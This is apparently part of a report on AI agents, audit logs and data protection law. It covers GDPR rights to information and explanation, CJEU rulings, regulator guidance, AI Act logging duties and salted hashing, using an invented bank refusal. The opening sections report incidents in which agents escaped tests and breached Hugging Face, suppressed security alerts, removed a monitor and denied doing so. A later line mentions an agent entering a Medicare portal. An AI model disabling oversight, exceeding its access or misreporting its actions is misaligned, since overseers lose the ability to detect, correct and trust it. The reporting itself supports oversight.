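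By contrast, the misalignment monitors were not active in the tests where the Hugging Face incident began in July. According to its technical report, OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' real capabilities. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour with its new monitors, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. The replay was a favourable test, because OpenAI had expanded the monitors in response to this incident, but it does show that the log contained enough evidence for an early warning if it had been monitored at the time. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reports that it now monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

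Fast detection can still come too late to prevent harm. According to OpenAI's customer documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitoring runs separately from the agent's work, so the agent may finish an action before the monitor flags it.

On 20 October, OpenAI publicly described two cases from about two weeks earlier in which agents doing its own engineering work had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring. One had suppressed alerts to the security team on 3 October, and the other had removed a monitor from a program. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery of the second case to 6 October, while The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* dates the removal itself to that day.

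Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that in the first case, the monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received them. Neither case got the highest severity rating, the only one that immediately pages the security team, and no automatic control stopped either run. A bank that sends itself a weekly test request to check its log should therefore also check that the resulting alert reaches a person.

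The records were more reliable than the agents' own accounts. When the user asked, the second agent denied removing the monitor, but OpenAI could establish from the records that it had. OpenAI could also determine that both agents had considered keeping the safeguards in place, but not why they decided otherwise. To find out whether the agents misunderstood the purpose of monitoring or tend to evade it, OpenAI plans to let them continue repeatedly from the same point, compare their behaviour in paired tests and examine the models' internal activity.

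## What the GDPR requires people to be told, and whether a log can supply it

The customer whose bank refused to raise her card limit has a right to information, whether or not a detector flagged the agent's run. Under the GDPR, the bank has to tell her some things before the agent starts and others when she asks. It must also let her challenge the refusal, and it must be able to prove that it followed the law. A log helps with most of these duties but does not fulfil any of them by itself.

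| Duty | When it applies | What a log contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Inform her about data she provides (Article 13) | When the bank collects them | Cannot meet it, though logs of past runs help the bank write an accurate notice |
| Inform her about data from other sources (Article 14) | Within a month at most | Helps by identifying the source |
| Give access and explain the logic (Article 15) | When she asks | Supplies many of the facts, but not the explanation |
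| Let her obtain a human review and contest the decision (Article 22) | After the decision | Cannot meet it, but gives the reviewer something to examine |
| Demonstrate compliance (Article 5(2)) | At all times | Helps a great deal, together with other documents |

### Information before the run

Article 13 covers data the customer provides herself, such as her request. When the bank collects this data, it must tell her who it is, why and on what legal basis it uses the data, who will receive it, how long the bank will keep it and what rights she has. If a decision falls under Article 22, which concerns automated decisions with serious effects, the bank must also give her meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. The bank cannot use a log to meet any of these duties, because it has to inform her before there is anything to record.

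Logs of earlier runs can still show whether the notice is accurate, even when the agent's design might not. In the invented figures for the bank's past runs, the agent switched from income source 1 to source 2 about 1% of the time. At 2,000 requests a day, that means 20 customers a day, or 7,300 a year, had their details sent to a company missing from a notice that names only source 1. Article 13 also allows the bank to describe categories of recipients, so it could write "companies that confirm income", which would cover both sources but tell the customer less.

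The AEPD expects that using agents will often add recipients of personal data, for example when an organisation sends data to another company's language model. The organisation must then tell people who those recipients are. It must also tell them if the agent changes how long their data is stored or makes additional automated decisions, and it must inform them before using existing data for a new purpose. Suppose the bank's agent started using card-limit requests to choose customers for loan offers before the bank had told them. An accurate log would document the bank's failure to inform them but would not remedy it.

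Article 14 covers data that the bank did not get from the customer herself, here the credit score and the income figure. The bank must tell her what kinds of data it obtained and where they came from. It must do so within a reasonable period of at most a month, or by its first message to her if it uses the data to communicate with her. The bank is exempt in some cases, such as when she already has the information or when providing it would take disproportionate effort.

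This deadline can fall after the data arrive, so a log can supply some of the content in time. The second agent received the income figure from source 2 at 10:02:39, and the refusal email went out nine seconds later. Software could have copied the source's name from the log into the email if the log recorded it.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the largest technology companies in Europe, also does much of its work before a product starts processing data. Legal 500's *DPC AI Insights Report* (2026) summarises the commission's own report of 24 September 2026. Between 2021 and 2025, the commission discussed about 180 AI products and services, including some agents, with companies. Nine launches were late or never happened as a result. Of the products that launched in the EU in 2024 and 2025, 59% received recommendations. The commission emphasised robust transparency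 because AI processing is new and often opaque.

The commission also asked companies with large language models to report how the models performed in actual use and to reassess their original risk assessments in light of the results. It treats evidence gathered after launch as an addition to the earlier duties. Articles 13 and 14 support this view, since neither exempts a company that can explain everything later.

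The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, chose Articles 12 to 14, which govern these notices, as the subject of its joint enforcement action for 2026, according to TechGDPR's *Data protection digest 4-18 Oct 2025* (2025). National authorities take part voluntarily. The action began in March, according to Buza and Giardini (2026) in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*.

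### Access on request

Under Article 15, the customer can ask the bank whether it processes her data and get a copy. She can also ask why it processes the data, who receives them, where it got any she did not provide, and the logic of automated decisions. The bank normally has a month to reply. A log is most useful to her for these requests, because they concern what actually happened.

In *Österreichische Post* (C-154/21, 2023), the EU Court of Justice held that a person who asks who received their data is generally entitled to the names of the actual recipients, not just their categories. The bank could therefore write "companies that confirm income" in its notice, but it has to name source 2 if she asks. If its software had merged the failed query and the retry into one log entry, the bank might not know which companies had received her details.

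*Pankki S* (C-579/21, 2023) concerned a Finnish bank's record of who had looked at a customer's data. The customer, who had also worked for the bank, wanted to know which colleagues had looked at his file, when and why. The Court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes. He could get the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions only if he needed them to exercise his rights, and the employees' own rights had to be taken into account. By the same reasoning, the card-limit customer could probably learn when and why the bank's agents read her file.

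She is not automatically entitled to the whole trace. In a case about the Austrian credit agency CRIF (C-487/21, 2023), the Court decided that a "copy" means a faithful and intelligible reproduction of the person's data. The company must provide extracts from documents or databases if the person could not otherwise understand the data or exercise her rights. The number 1,900 means little without the entry showing that it is a monthly income and came from source 2, so she has a good argument for getting an extract of that entry.

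The AEPD says that using an agent should not reduce people's ability to exercise their rights. It wants organisations to design the agent's memory and logs to support requests to exercise these rights. Searching for the customer's name isn't enough, because the second agent's summary might contain only the words "not affordable" and the run's identifier. Outside services may keep further data about her in their own logs. Employees who give an agent instructions can also have access rights, since their prompts may be personal data about them.

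### Which step is the decision

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An effect is significant if it can greatly influence someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, last a long time, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. Many uses of agents fall outside Article 22. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that finds events online and sends employees summaries matching their declared interests.

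Refusing a higher card limit is close to the regulation's example, the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A bank could still argue that a customer who keeps her €2,000 limit suffers no significant effect. That argument would be weaker if she needed the money for something important and had no other source of credit.

Even if the effect is significant, it may be unclear which step is the decision. The Court dealt with this question in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to make their payments. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA for information about her data. The agency told her her score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, and argued that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

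The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also pointed out that otherwise the agency would not have to explain its logic because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

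In the card-limit run, there are at least three candidates:

- **The credit score.** If the bank's agent relied strongly on it, the credit service made an automated decision and owes the customer an explanation of its own. In the invented tests of the run, a better score did not change the refusal, which is evidence against this.
- **The second agent's finding that the limit was not affordable.** In those tests, the income behind this finding did change the outcome. If the bank runs both agents, it is answerable for the finding either way. If another company decides for itself how to assess affordability and sells the results, it could be in SCHUFA's position.
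- **The first agent's refusal.** This is a decision on any reading, because it ended the request and no person took part.

The income figure is probably not a decision, even though it determined the outcome, because Source 2 supplied a fact about the customer, whereas SCHUFA evaluated her likely future behaviour. Source 2 is still responsible for the accuracy of its data.

A log can help show how strongly one company relies on another's score. Suppose the bank's agent refused 970 of the last 1,000 customers with a low score and 200 of the last 1,000 with a high score. That would suggest strong reliance, although some of the difference could come from income, because people with low scores may also earn less. The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

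A log can also show whether a human was meaningfully involved in a decision. The bank might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm every refusal. If the log showed that employees took a median of three seconds to confirm a refusal and never changed one, the bank would find it hard to argue that they had made the decisions.

### Human review

In *SCHUFA*, the Court read Article 22 as a general prohibition, which applies even if the person affected does not invoke it. It does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the customer obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

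A log cannot meet these requirements, because someone at the bank has to listen to the customer and be able to change the result. But it does improve the review, because a reviewer who sees only the refusal can do little more than run the same check again. With the trace, the reviewer can notice that the income came from an unusual source and ask the customer for a payslip.

The AEPD also reminds organisations of the limits on automated decisions that involve children or sensitive data, such as health information. If the customer's file mentioned an illness, the log could show whether the agent had received that part of the file, but not whether the illness influenced the refusal.

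### The procedure actually applied

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court explained what "meaningful information about the logic involved" means. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. She asked the agency to explain the assessment.

The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, because she needs it to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. According to the Court, telling her how much the result would have differed if her data had been different might be enough.

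This judgment requires something like a log, but the bank cannot send the log as the explanation. The word "actually" means that the bank cannot merely repeat its general policy, since the run may have departed from it, so the bank needs a record of what its agents did. But a trace of two agents and all their tool calls is the kind of step-by-step description that the Court found insufficient. The bank has to select what mattered and explain it in ordinary language.

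How well it can do this depends on how the agent reached the refusal. If a program applied a fixed rule, the bank can state that rule. If a language model weighed the customer's overall circumstances, the log may not contain the principles the model applied, and the model's written reasoning is not a reliable substitute for them.

The bank could then rerun the agent many times with different incomes and tell the customer that a higher income would probably have led to approval. This resembles the comparison the Court suggested, but the Court was considering a credit score, whereas an agent can give different answers to the same request. It is unsettled whether a probability is enough to satisfy the GDPR.

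### Trade secrets

Both credit agencies wanted to keep parts of their methods secret. The bank may also want to protect its limits for approval, and the credit service its formula. Under the GDPR's preamble, access should not harm trade secrets, but protecting them must not lead a company to refuse all information.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court held that a company must give the information to the data protection authority or a court if it believes the information contains a trade secret. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected national rules, such as Austria's, that exclude access in principle whenever a trade secret is at stake.

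A log can be useful in this procedure even if the customer never sees most of it. The bank can give the authority the full trace and the rule, and the authority can check whether the short explanation given to the customer matches them. The bank would struggle to keep the rule itself secret, though, because an explanation that omits the reason for the refusal would not help her contest it.

### A draft explanation

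Suppose the bank applies the fixed rule from the earlier example, under which the monthly payment (5% of the limit) may not exceed 12% of income. A limit of €5,000 then requires an income of at least €250 ÷ 0.12 ≈ €2,083.33. With an income of €1,900, the highest permitted limit is €228 ÷ 0.05 = €4,560. The left-hand column of the table is a draft of what the bank could write to the customer.

| Explanation for the customer | Where the bank gets it |
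|---|---|
| Our software refused your request for a card limit of €5,000. No employee took part in the decision. | Log |
| The monthly payment on a fully used card may not exceed 12% of your income. For a limit of €5,000, the payment would be €250. | The bank's rule. The log can identify the version in force. |
| We used a monthly income of €1,900, which allows a payment of up to €228. | Log for the income, rule for the €228 |
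| This figure came from income source 2, because our usual source did not reply. A credit officer should have approved the change, but nobody did. | Log, if it records errors and approvals, and the bank's rule on approvals |
| We also obtained a credit score from a credit service. It did not affect this refusal. | Log for the query, rule for its lack of effect |
| With an income of €2,084 or more, you would have passed this test. With €1,900, the highest limit it allows is €4,560. | Calculation from the rule |
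| If the income is wrong, please send us proof. You can also give us your view and ask for a review by an employee who can change the decision. | The bank's procedures |

A real letter would name the companies and mention the customer's right to complain to the data protection authority. The log supplies most of the facts about the run, but the reason for the refusal comes from the rule. The offer of a review helps only if the bank has staff to carry it out. The sentence about €4,560 may be the most useful one for the customer, and it isn't in the log.

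The bank's lawyers would probably object to the sentence about the missing approval, since the two rulings do not expressly require a company to admit breaking its own rules. But a letter that described only the usual procedure would leave out the one the bank actually applied, and the customer would have less reason to question the income figure.

### Proof of compliance

Article 5(2) makes the bank responsible for following the regulation's principles and for being able to demonstrate that it does. This is the duty a log serves best. A log can show what data the agents used, which companies received the data and whether a person reviewed the result. It can also help prove that the bank met its duties before the run. For example, an entry showing that the website displayed version 7 of the privacy notice at 10:01:40 is evidence that the customer received the information, provided the bank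 has also kept version 7.

The bank needs other documents to establish why it considered an automated decision necessary, whether it had a valid legal basis and how it assessed the risks in advance, because a log does not establish these things. The AEPD expects organisations to update their formal record of processing activities when an agent changes the recipients, the types of data or the storage periods. Depending on the effect on people, they may also have to collect evidence beyond the formal requirements, for example by running tests or studying incidents at other organisations.

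According to Legal 500, the Irish commission likewise stresses detailed documentation of a company's choices. Some companies have used the reports they had to write after a launch as evidence of compliance. The commission never certifies in its discussions with companies that a product complies with the GDPR, so a company cannot cite a successful launch as proof of compliance.

The evidence can also count against the bank, as the record of the missing approval would. A regulator might still prefer unfavorable evidence to no account of what happened.

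### The position in the UK

The UK has its own version of the GDPR, which increasingly differs from the EU's. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with rules that allow automated decisions in more situations but still require safeguards. These include giving people information about the decisions, letting them make representations and contest the result, and providing human intervention. *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* were decided after the UK left the EU's legal system, so British courts may consider them but do not have to follow them.

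Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) describes the call for evidence on agents that the ICO opened on 8 October 2026. An agent's sources and recipients can change with every run, so the ICO questions whether one general explanation before a workflow begins is enough. It accepts that further prompts, notifications and approval steps may add "friction" for users, but suggests they may be necessary to comply with the law.

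Sending more messages may not leave people better informed. Users of coding agents approve nearly all permission requests, and customers would probably skim frequent notices in much the same way. The bank could limit this by sending an extra notice only when a run departs from what the bank had described. In the card-limit case, it could have told the customer before the refusal that its usual source of income data was not responding, and offered to let her upload a payslip instead. If 1% of runs departed from the description, the bank would send about 20 such notices a day.

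The ICO treats logging separately. It expects organisations to be able to reconstruct what happened when an agent behaves unexpectedly, and mentions logs as one way to do this. It also wants them to consider the whole workflow when they assess whether a decision is automated, because several small decisions can together have a significant effect. Having a person take part at one point does not necessarily amount to meaningful human involvement. The reviewer should have the authority to change the outcome, enough training to understand the system, and access to the factors it relied on, which a log can provide.

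Companies other than the one customers deal with may also have these duties. Some developers told the ICO that they are controllers only for an agent's initial development, maintenance and security. The ICO replied that whoever sets an agent's permissions, protocols and access controls may also be determining how it processes personal data, which could make them a controller.

These are early positions. According to Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, the call for evidence closed on 20 November and the ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027. The ICO is also preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Malcolm is particularly concerned that people may not learn about the risks of the permissions they give an agent. One of his examples is an agent that looks through someone's contacts to send invitations. Neither a notice to the user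 nor a log on the user's account informs those contacts.

### The Global Privacy Assembly

In November 2026, the Global Privacy Assembly, an international forum of data protection authorities, adopted a resolution on privacy-protective agentic AI at its meeting in Brussels. Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, was the resolution's main sponsor, and the ICO co-sponsored it. More than 200 representatives of authorities from 80 countries attended the closed sessions, according to LSDI's *GPA 2026*.

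According to LSDI's *IA agentica, la GPA richiama la supervisione umana*, the resolution stresses that data protection duties apply to agents and that human oversight is important. HK01's *私隱公署打擊「起底」奪全球執法大獎 牽頭草擬代理式AI私隱決議* (2026) reports that it also urges organisations to consider privacy risks when they design or use agents, and encourages developers to look for innovative solutions. The Assembly cannot make law, so the resolution does not change what the card-limit customer can demand, but it makes it harder for a company to argue that regulators regard agents as exempt because they act on their own.

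### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a separate law that regulates AI systems according to their risks, gives people another right to an explanation. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

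The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the bank's agent would probably qualify. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated. If a credit officer carefully considered the agent's recommendation and then refused the request, the customer might lose her rights under Article 22 but could still invoke Article 86. The bank's log would help it describe the agent's role, but the officer would also have to record what they had considered. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it mainly fills gaps left by the GDPR.

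The customer may have to wait before she can use Article 86. IoD Ireland's *AI Round Up EU and Irish Developments* lists the main provisions that authorities could enforce from 2 August 2026, which concern certain transparency duties, prohibited practices and general-purpose models. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems of this kind until December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those rules, but it applies only to systems classified as high-risk, so its practical value before then is doubtful.

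### Proposed changes to the GDPR

Some GDPR duties may also change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One amendment would let a company rely on a contract as the ground for an automated decision even if a person could have made the decision instead.

In October 2026, the member states' governments agreed on a position that would relax some information duties in specific low-risk situations and simplify the handling of unfounded or excessive requests, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). An automated refusal of credit is unlikely to count as low-risk. Negotiations can start only once the European Parliament has adopted its own position, so the bank must still comply with the current Articles 13 to 15 and 22.

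## Limits the GDPR places on the log itself

The log that helps the bank explain its refusal is also another copy of the customer's data. It contains her income and credit score, she probably does not know it exists, and the bank keeps it mainly in case someone asks questions later. The GDPR permits this only if the bank has a specific purpose for the log, records no more than that purpose requires, keeps the data secure, and deletes it when it is no longer needed.

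### Whose data a log contains

An entry can be personal data without containing a name. Step 4b of the card-limit trace consists of a time, an agent, a source and an income of €1,900. The run identifier links it to step 1, which contains the customer number, so the bank can tell whose income it is.

The log also holds data about people other than the customer. If the agent opened an email to find the customer's payslip, it might copy the name of a payroll clerk and the addresses of her colleagues into the log. The AEPD warns that agents with access to emails and meeting minutes collect data about such third parties, and that logs may include people who have nothing to do with the task. Employees also appear in the log when they instruct the agent or approve its actions.

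An agent's log can contain the same data many times. The harness sends the whole context to the model at each step, so a customer file that the agent reads at the first of 40 steps is also in the input at the other 39. Software that saves every input in full stores the file 40 times, counting the original reply from the database. The bank could instead store the file once and refer to it in later entries.

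Article 5 of the GDPR applies to all this data. Under purpose limitation, a bank that keeps a log to investigate faults and complaints cannot simply use it to pick customers for loan offers. The AEPD gives tuning language models as an example of unauthorised reuse. Using the log to learn the usual pattern of runs for anomaly detection is closer to the original purpose, but the bank should still state this use from the start. The AEPD accepts the organisation's legitimate interest as a legal basis for security logging, provided the logging really serves security and is necessary and proportionate.

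The bank has to be able to prove that it complies with the GDPR's principles, and one of those is data minimisation. A log that records everything would therefore be evidence against the bank, even if the bank kept it to prove compliance.

### The Spanish authority's measures

The AEPD describes logs as a "shadow memory" that can protect or harm people. Logs let an organisation audit an agent and deter abuse, but they can also become what the authority calls "hyper-surveillance". The AEPD distinguishes a risk, such as a leak that may never happen, from an impact that is certain. Recording everything someone writes affects their rights even if nobody misuses the record, so strong security does not justify recording too much.

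Its guidance recommends four main measures for logs. Organisations should record only what they need for adequate traceability and security, and pseudonymise the entries by replacing names with codes and storing the list that links the two elsewhere. They should also set expiry dates for each category of data and each component, and keep content out of the logs of components that several tasks share.

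The last measure is the most specific to agents. The bank may use one language model for card limits, mortgages, complaints and its own personnel files. If the model's server logs every prompt, data about the same person from unrelated tasks accumulate in one place, possibly at another company. The AEPD advises that a shared component like this record only each request's source and type. The content can go into a separate log for each task, with its own access rules and expiry date.

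Applied to the bank, the measures might produce a schedule like this one. The periods are invented, because the GDPR does not set any.

| Data | Who can read them | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model's log: origin and type of each request | Technical staff | 6 months |
| Card-limit log: times, agents, tools, sources, errors, approvals | Auditors and complaints staff | 12 months |
| Incomes, scores and other content | Complaints staff, once there is a complaint | 12 months, or until a dispute ends |
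| Full context and settings for replay, flagged runs only | Investigators | 90 days |
| List linking codes to employees | Two named people acting together | 12 months |

OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to discover its agent's entry into the Medicare portal, so keeping logs for 90 days would have been just enough to preserve the record of it, and 30 days would have been too short. But a longer log exposes more data if someone steals it. At 2,000 requests a day, a 12-month log holds the details of up to 730,000 requests, compared with 60,000 for a 30-day log.

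Some of the AEPD's closing measures call for more recording. For traceability, it wants logs of the information handled in all reasoning processes, the sources consulted and the services used, including inputs and outputs. To make a decision repeatable, it suggests keeping the inputs, the intermediate data and the settings that control randomness. An engineer who followed these measures literally would store much of the data that the AEPD's pages on minimisation say to leave out.

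The guidance sets no exact limit, but it advises organisations to choose measures because evidence shows that they work, and to avoid "security theatre". On that basis, the bank can easily justify recording which source supplied an income figure, since it needs this to answer the customer. Keeping the full context and random settings of every run would be harder to justify, because if the model runs on a provider's servers, the bank probably cannot repeat a run exactly even with that data. Keeping the data only for flagged runs is a reasonable compromise, though the bank will not have it when a run that looked normal leads to a complaint six months later.

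### Employees as subjects of the log

The AEPD warns that an agent's memory, metadata and logs can together be used to build detailed profiles of people's behaviour, including employees'. Suppose credit officers at a bank review an agent's decisions to refuse credit. To show that the review is meaningful, the bank has to record how long each officer spends on a case and how often they overrule the agent. The bank can also see from these entries when officers take breaks, who works fastest and whose speed drops in the afternoon. It has a good reason to collect the data, but that reason may not justify using them in a pay review.

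Pseudonymisation gives limited protection. The bank could report the median review time for a whole team and store individuals under codes. But if only one officer works on Sundays, anyone with the rota can identify that officer from the timestamps.

The AEPD also suggests using a new token for each interaction between the agent and an outside service, so that the service cannot build a profile of the employee. The bank itself may still need to connect several runs, because if every run carried an unrelated code, it could not detect an employee who has the agent open a neighbour's file once a week. The AEPD lists preventing abuse by employees among the purposes of traceability. The bank can serve both aims by storing the list that links the codes separately and opening it only when there are signs of misconduct.

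How far an employer may go depends partly on the country, because the GDPR lets member states adopt more specific rules for employment.

### The AI Act's duty to keep logs

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, which probably include the bank's agent. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires such a system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, or monitoring its operation.

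Two further articles cover how long to keep the logs. Article 19 applies to the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and offers it or puts it into service under its own name. Article 26 applies to the deployer, which uses the system. A bank that builds its own agent would be both. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Banks and other financial institutions with documentation duties under EU financial law keep the logs as part of that documentation.

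This conflicts with the GDPR less than it seems to. Article 12 lists particular items to record, such as the times of each use and the input that led to a match, only for certain remote biometric identification systems. For a credit agent, it requires a log of relevant events, not a copy of the customer's file at every step. The six-month minimum also applies "unless provided otherwise" in other law, in particular data protection law.

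The exception is hard to apply because the GDPR sets no specific retention period that could override the six months. The bank's schedule, for example, deletes replay data after 90 days. If that data counts as automatically generated logs, the bank would have to argue that the principle of storage limitation requires the earlier deletion. It could also argue that the data goes beyond the events Article 12 covers. No court has settled the point, so it is safer for the bank not to record automatically anything it would be unwilling to keep for six months.

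The same article requires employers to inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The duty protects workers who will be subject to the system, so it might not cover an officer who only reviews its refusals. The officer would still have a GDPR right to be told about the log.

### Postponed dates and unfinished standards

None of these logging duties applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The regulation attributes the delay partly to late technical standards, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

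The amended Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the bank introduces its agent in 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, the agent might never have to meet Article 12. Suppliers often replace their language models, so it could become important whether that counts as a significant change. The GDPR has no such exemption, and its limits on the log apply now.

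Two standards are meant to turn the general wording of Article 12 into technical requirements. The international one is ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). Voting on it ended on 10 February 2026, and ISO lists it as "under publication", with final production steps that can take up to seven weeks.

The European standard, prEN 18229-1, is further behind. The draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), builds on the international standard, and Europe's standards bodies sent it out for comment in May 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), an early June article on how the two fit together, stressed that neither was final.

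Judging by its table of contents, the draft will do little to reconcile logging with data protection. One clause covers storage and retention, and another covers log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy, but together they take up less than a page. The bank will probably still have to decide how much content to record and when to delete it.

### Access when an agent read the file

Under *Pankki S*, a bank's customer can learn when and why staff looked at his file, but not normally who they were, partly because employees who follow the bank's instructions are not "recipients" of the data under the GDPR. The Court did not have to consider software that reads files by itself.

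When an agent reads the card-limit customer's file, the purpose is the task for which the bank used the data, such as assessing her request, and not the model's reasoning. The bank can therefore state the purpose reliably if it records which task each run belonged to. If an agent with broad permissions opened her file while working on something else, the bank would have no good explanation for the access and might have discovered a breach of its own rules.

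The argument for withholding the reader's identity is much weaker when the reader is an agent. Software has no privacy to protect, and "agent B, version 2" normally identifies nobody. But if only one employee uses that agent, its name identifies the employee, and the reasoning in *Pankki S* applies again. The GDPR also doesn't clearly entitle the customer to the agent's name, because an agent, like an employee, is not a recipient. The company that runs the agent for the bank is a recipient, so the customer can generally learn that company's name by asking who received her data, and this is probably more useful to her than the agent's name.

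Agents also make it easier for an employee to hide. Suppose a bank employee tells the agent to summarise a former partner's account. The customer database may record only the agent's login. The employee was not following the bank's instructions, so the protection the Court described fits this case poorly, and the former partner may need the employee's name to take action. The bank can provide it only if the log links the database query to the employee's prompt. That link is personal data about the employee, but deleting it in the name of minimisation would protect the employee instead of the former partner.

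The AEPD suggests that organisations could go further than the law requires by giving people access to records of how an agent processed their data and who it sent the data to. The bank would first have to remove other people's data from the copy it shares.

If the customer shows that her income is €2,900, the bank has to correct the figure in its customer database. It should leave the original log entry in place and add a correction. The entry for step 4b still accurately records the figure the bank used, and overwriting it would hide the reason for the refusal.

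### Deleting an income without breaking the chain

The customer can also have her data erased in certain cases, for example when the bank no longer needs them. The bank can refuse while it needs the data for a legal claim or while EU or national law requires it to keep them. Once neither reason applies, it must delete the data even if she never asks.

If the log is a hash chain, deleting the income from an entry makes the check fail just as tampering would. The bank can avoid this by storing the content separately and putting only its hash in the chain.

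For step 4b, the separate store holds the content c = "1900". The software computes d = H(c) = 4f2a and writes this entry:

e<sub>2</sub> = 10:02:39, second agent, income source 2, content hash 4f2a

With h<sub>1</sub> = 7c1e from the previous entry, the chain continues with

h<sub>2</sub> = H(h<sub>1</sub> || e<sub>2</sub>) = d417.

These hashes are again invented. An auditor can now make two separate checks:

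| What happens to the income | Check of the chain | Check of the content |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Passes: d417 | Passes: 4f2a |
| Someone changes it to 2900 | Passes: d417 | Fails: 88c0, not 4f2a |
| The bank deletes it | Passes: d417 | No longer possible |

The chain still verifies after the deletion because e<sub>2</sub> never contained the income. The auditor can confirm that the second agent queried source 2 at 10:02:39 and that nobody has altered the entry, but not what income the source returned. A dishonest bank could therefore delete an embarrassing figure and claim it did so for data protection. To guard against this, the bank should log every deletion in an entry that names the rule and the person or program that applied it.

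### Guessing the value behind a hash

The income has gone from the store, but its hash is still in the chain. Nobody can run the hash function backwards, yet anyone who has the entry can try likely incomes:

H("1898") = 2e90

H("1899") = c75b

H("1900") = 4f2a

The third attempt matches, so the income was €1,900. At 15 microseconds per attempt, a computer can try all 20,001 whole-euro amounts from 0 to 20,000 in 0.3 seconds. A date of birth is no safer, since the past 100 years contain only about 36,500 dates. Even a long letter may be easy to guess if the bank uses a template in which only the name and the amount vary. Deleting such content but keeping a plain hash gives little protection, because someone with the hash can still find the content by guessing.

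The usual remedy is a salt, a random value r that the software adds before hashing:

d = H(r || c)

A 16-byte salt has 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, possible values. Someone who guessed the right income but did not know the salt would need about 10<sup>19</sup> years to try every salt at a trillion attempts per second. The salt protects against guessing only if the bank stores it with the income and deletes both. Websites often keep a password's salt next to its hash, where it serves a different purpose, but in the bank's chain a salt next to the hash would allow the same guessing as before.

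A keyed hash uses a secret key instead. If the whole log shares one key, outsiders cannot test their guesses, but the bank still can, because it must keep the key for its other customers. Equal incomes also produce equal codes, so a clerk who knows one customer's income could find everyone else who earns the same. Using a separate key for each customer avoids both problems, and the bank can disable all of a customer's codes by deleting that customer's key.

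| What the bank uses | Who can test guesses after the deletion |
|---|---|
| Plain hash | Anyone who has the entry |
| Salt that stays in the chain | Anyone who has the entry |
| New salt for each value, which the bank deletes with the value | Nobody, if no copy of the salt survives |
| One key for the whole log | The bank, and anyone who obtains the key |
| One key for each customer, which the bank deletes | Nobody, if no copy of the key survives |

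One key per customer is easier to manage, but a separate salt for each value lets the bank delete her income and keep her score. Both methods fail if a backup still contains the key or salt. The rest of the entry may also identify her. It gives the time as 10:02:39, and the bank's email system may show that she received a refusal nine seconds later. The bank therefore also has to delete or blur such links.

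Some of the evidence could survive if the bank gave the customer the income figure and its salt when answering her access request. For as long as she chose to keep both, she could produce them in court, and anyone could check that they match the hash in the chain, even after the bank had deleted its own copy.

### Hashes and pseudonyms as personal data

The European Data Protection Board discussed the same problem in *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*, issued for consultation in April 2025. The Board advises organisations to avoid storing personal data on a blockchain if this would conflict with data protection principles. It prefers that they keep the data elsewhere and put only something like a salted or keyed hash on the chain. Such a hash can still be personal data while the original and the secret exist. Deleting both can leave a value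 on the chain that no longer relates to an identifiable person.

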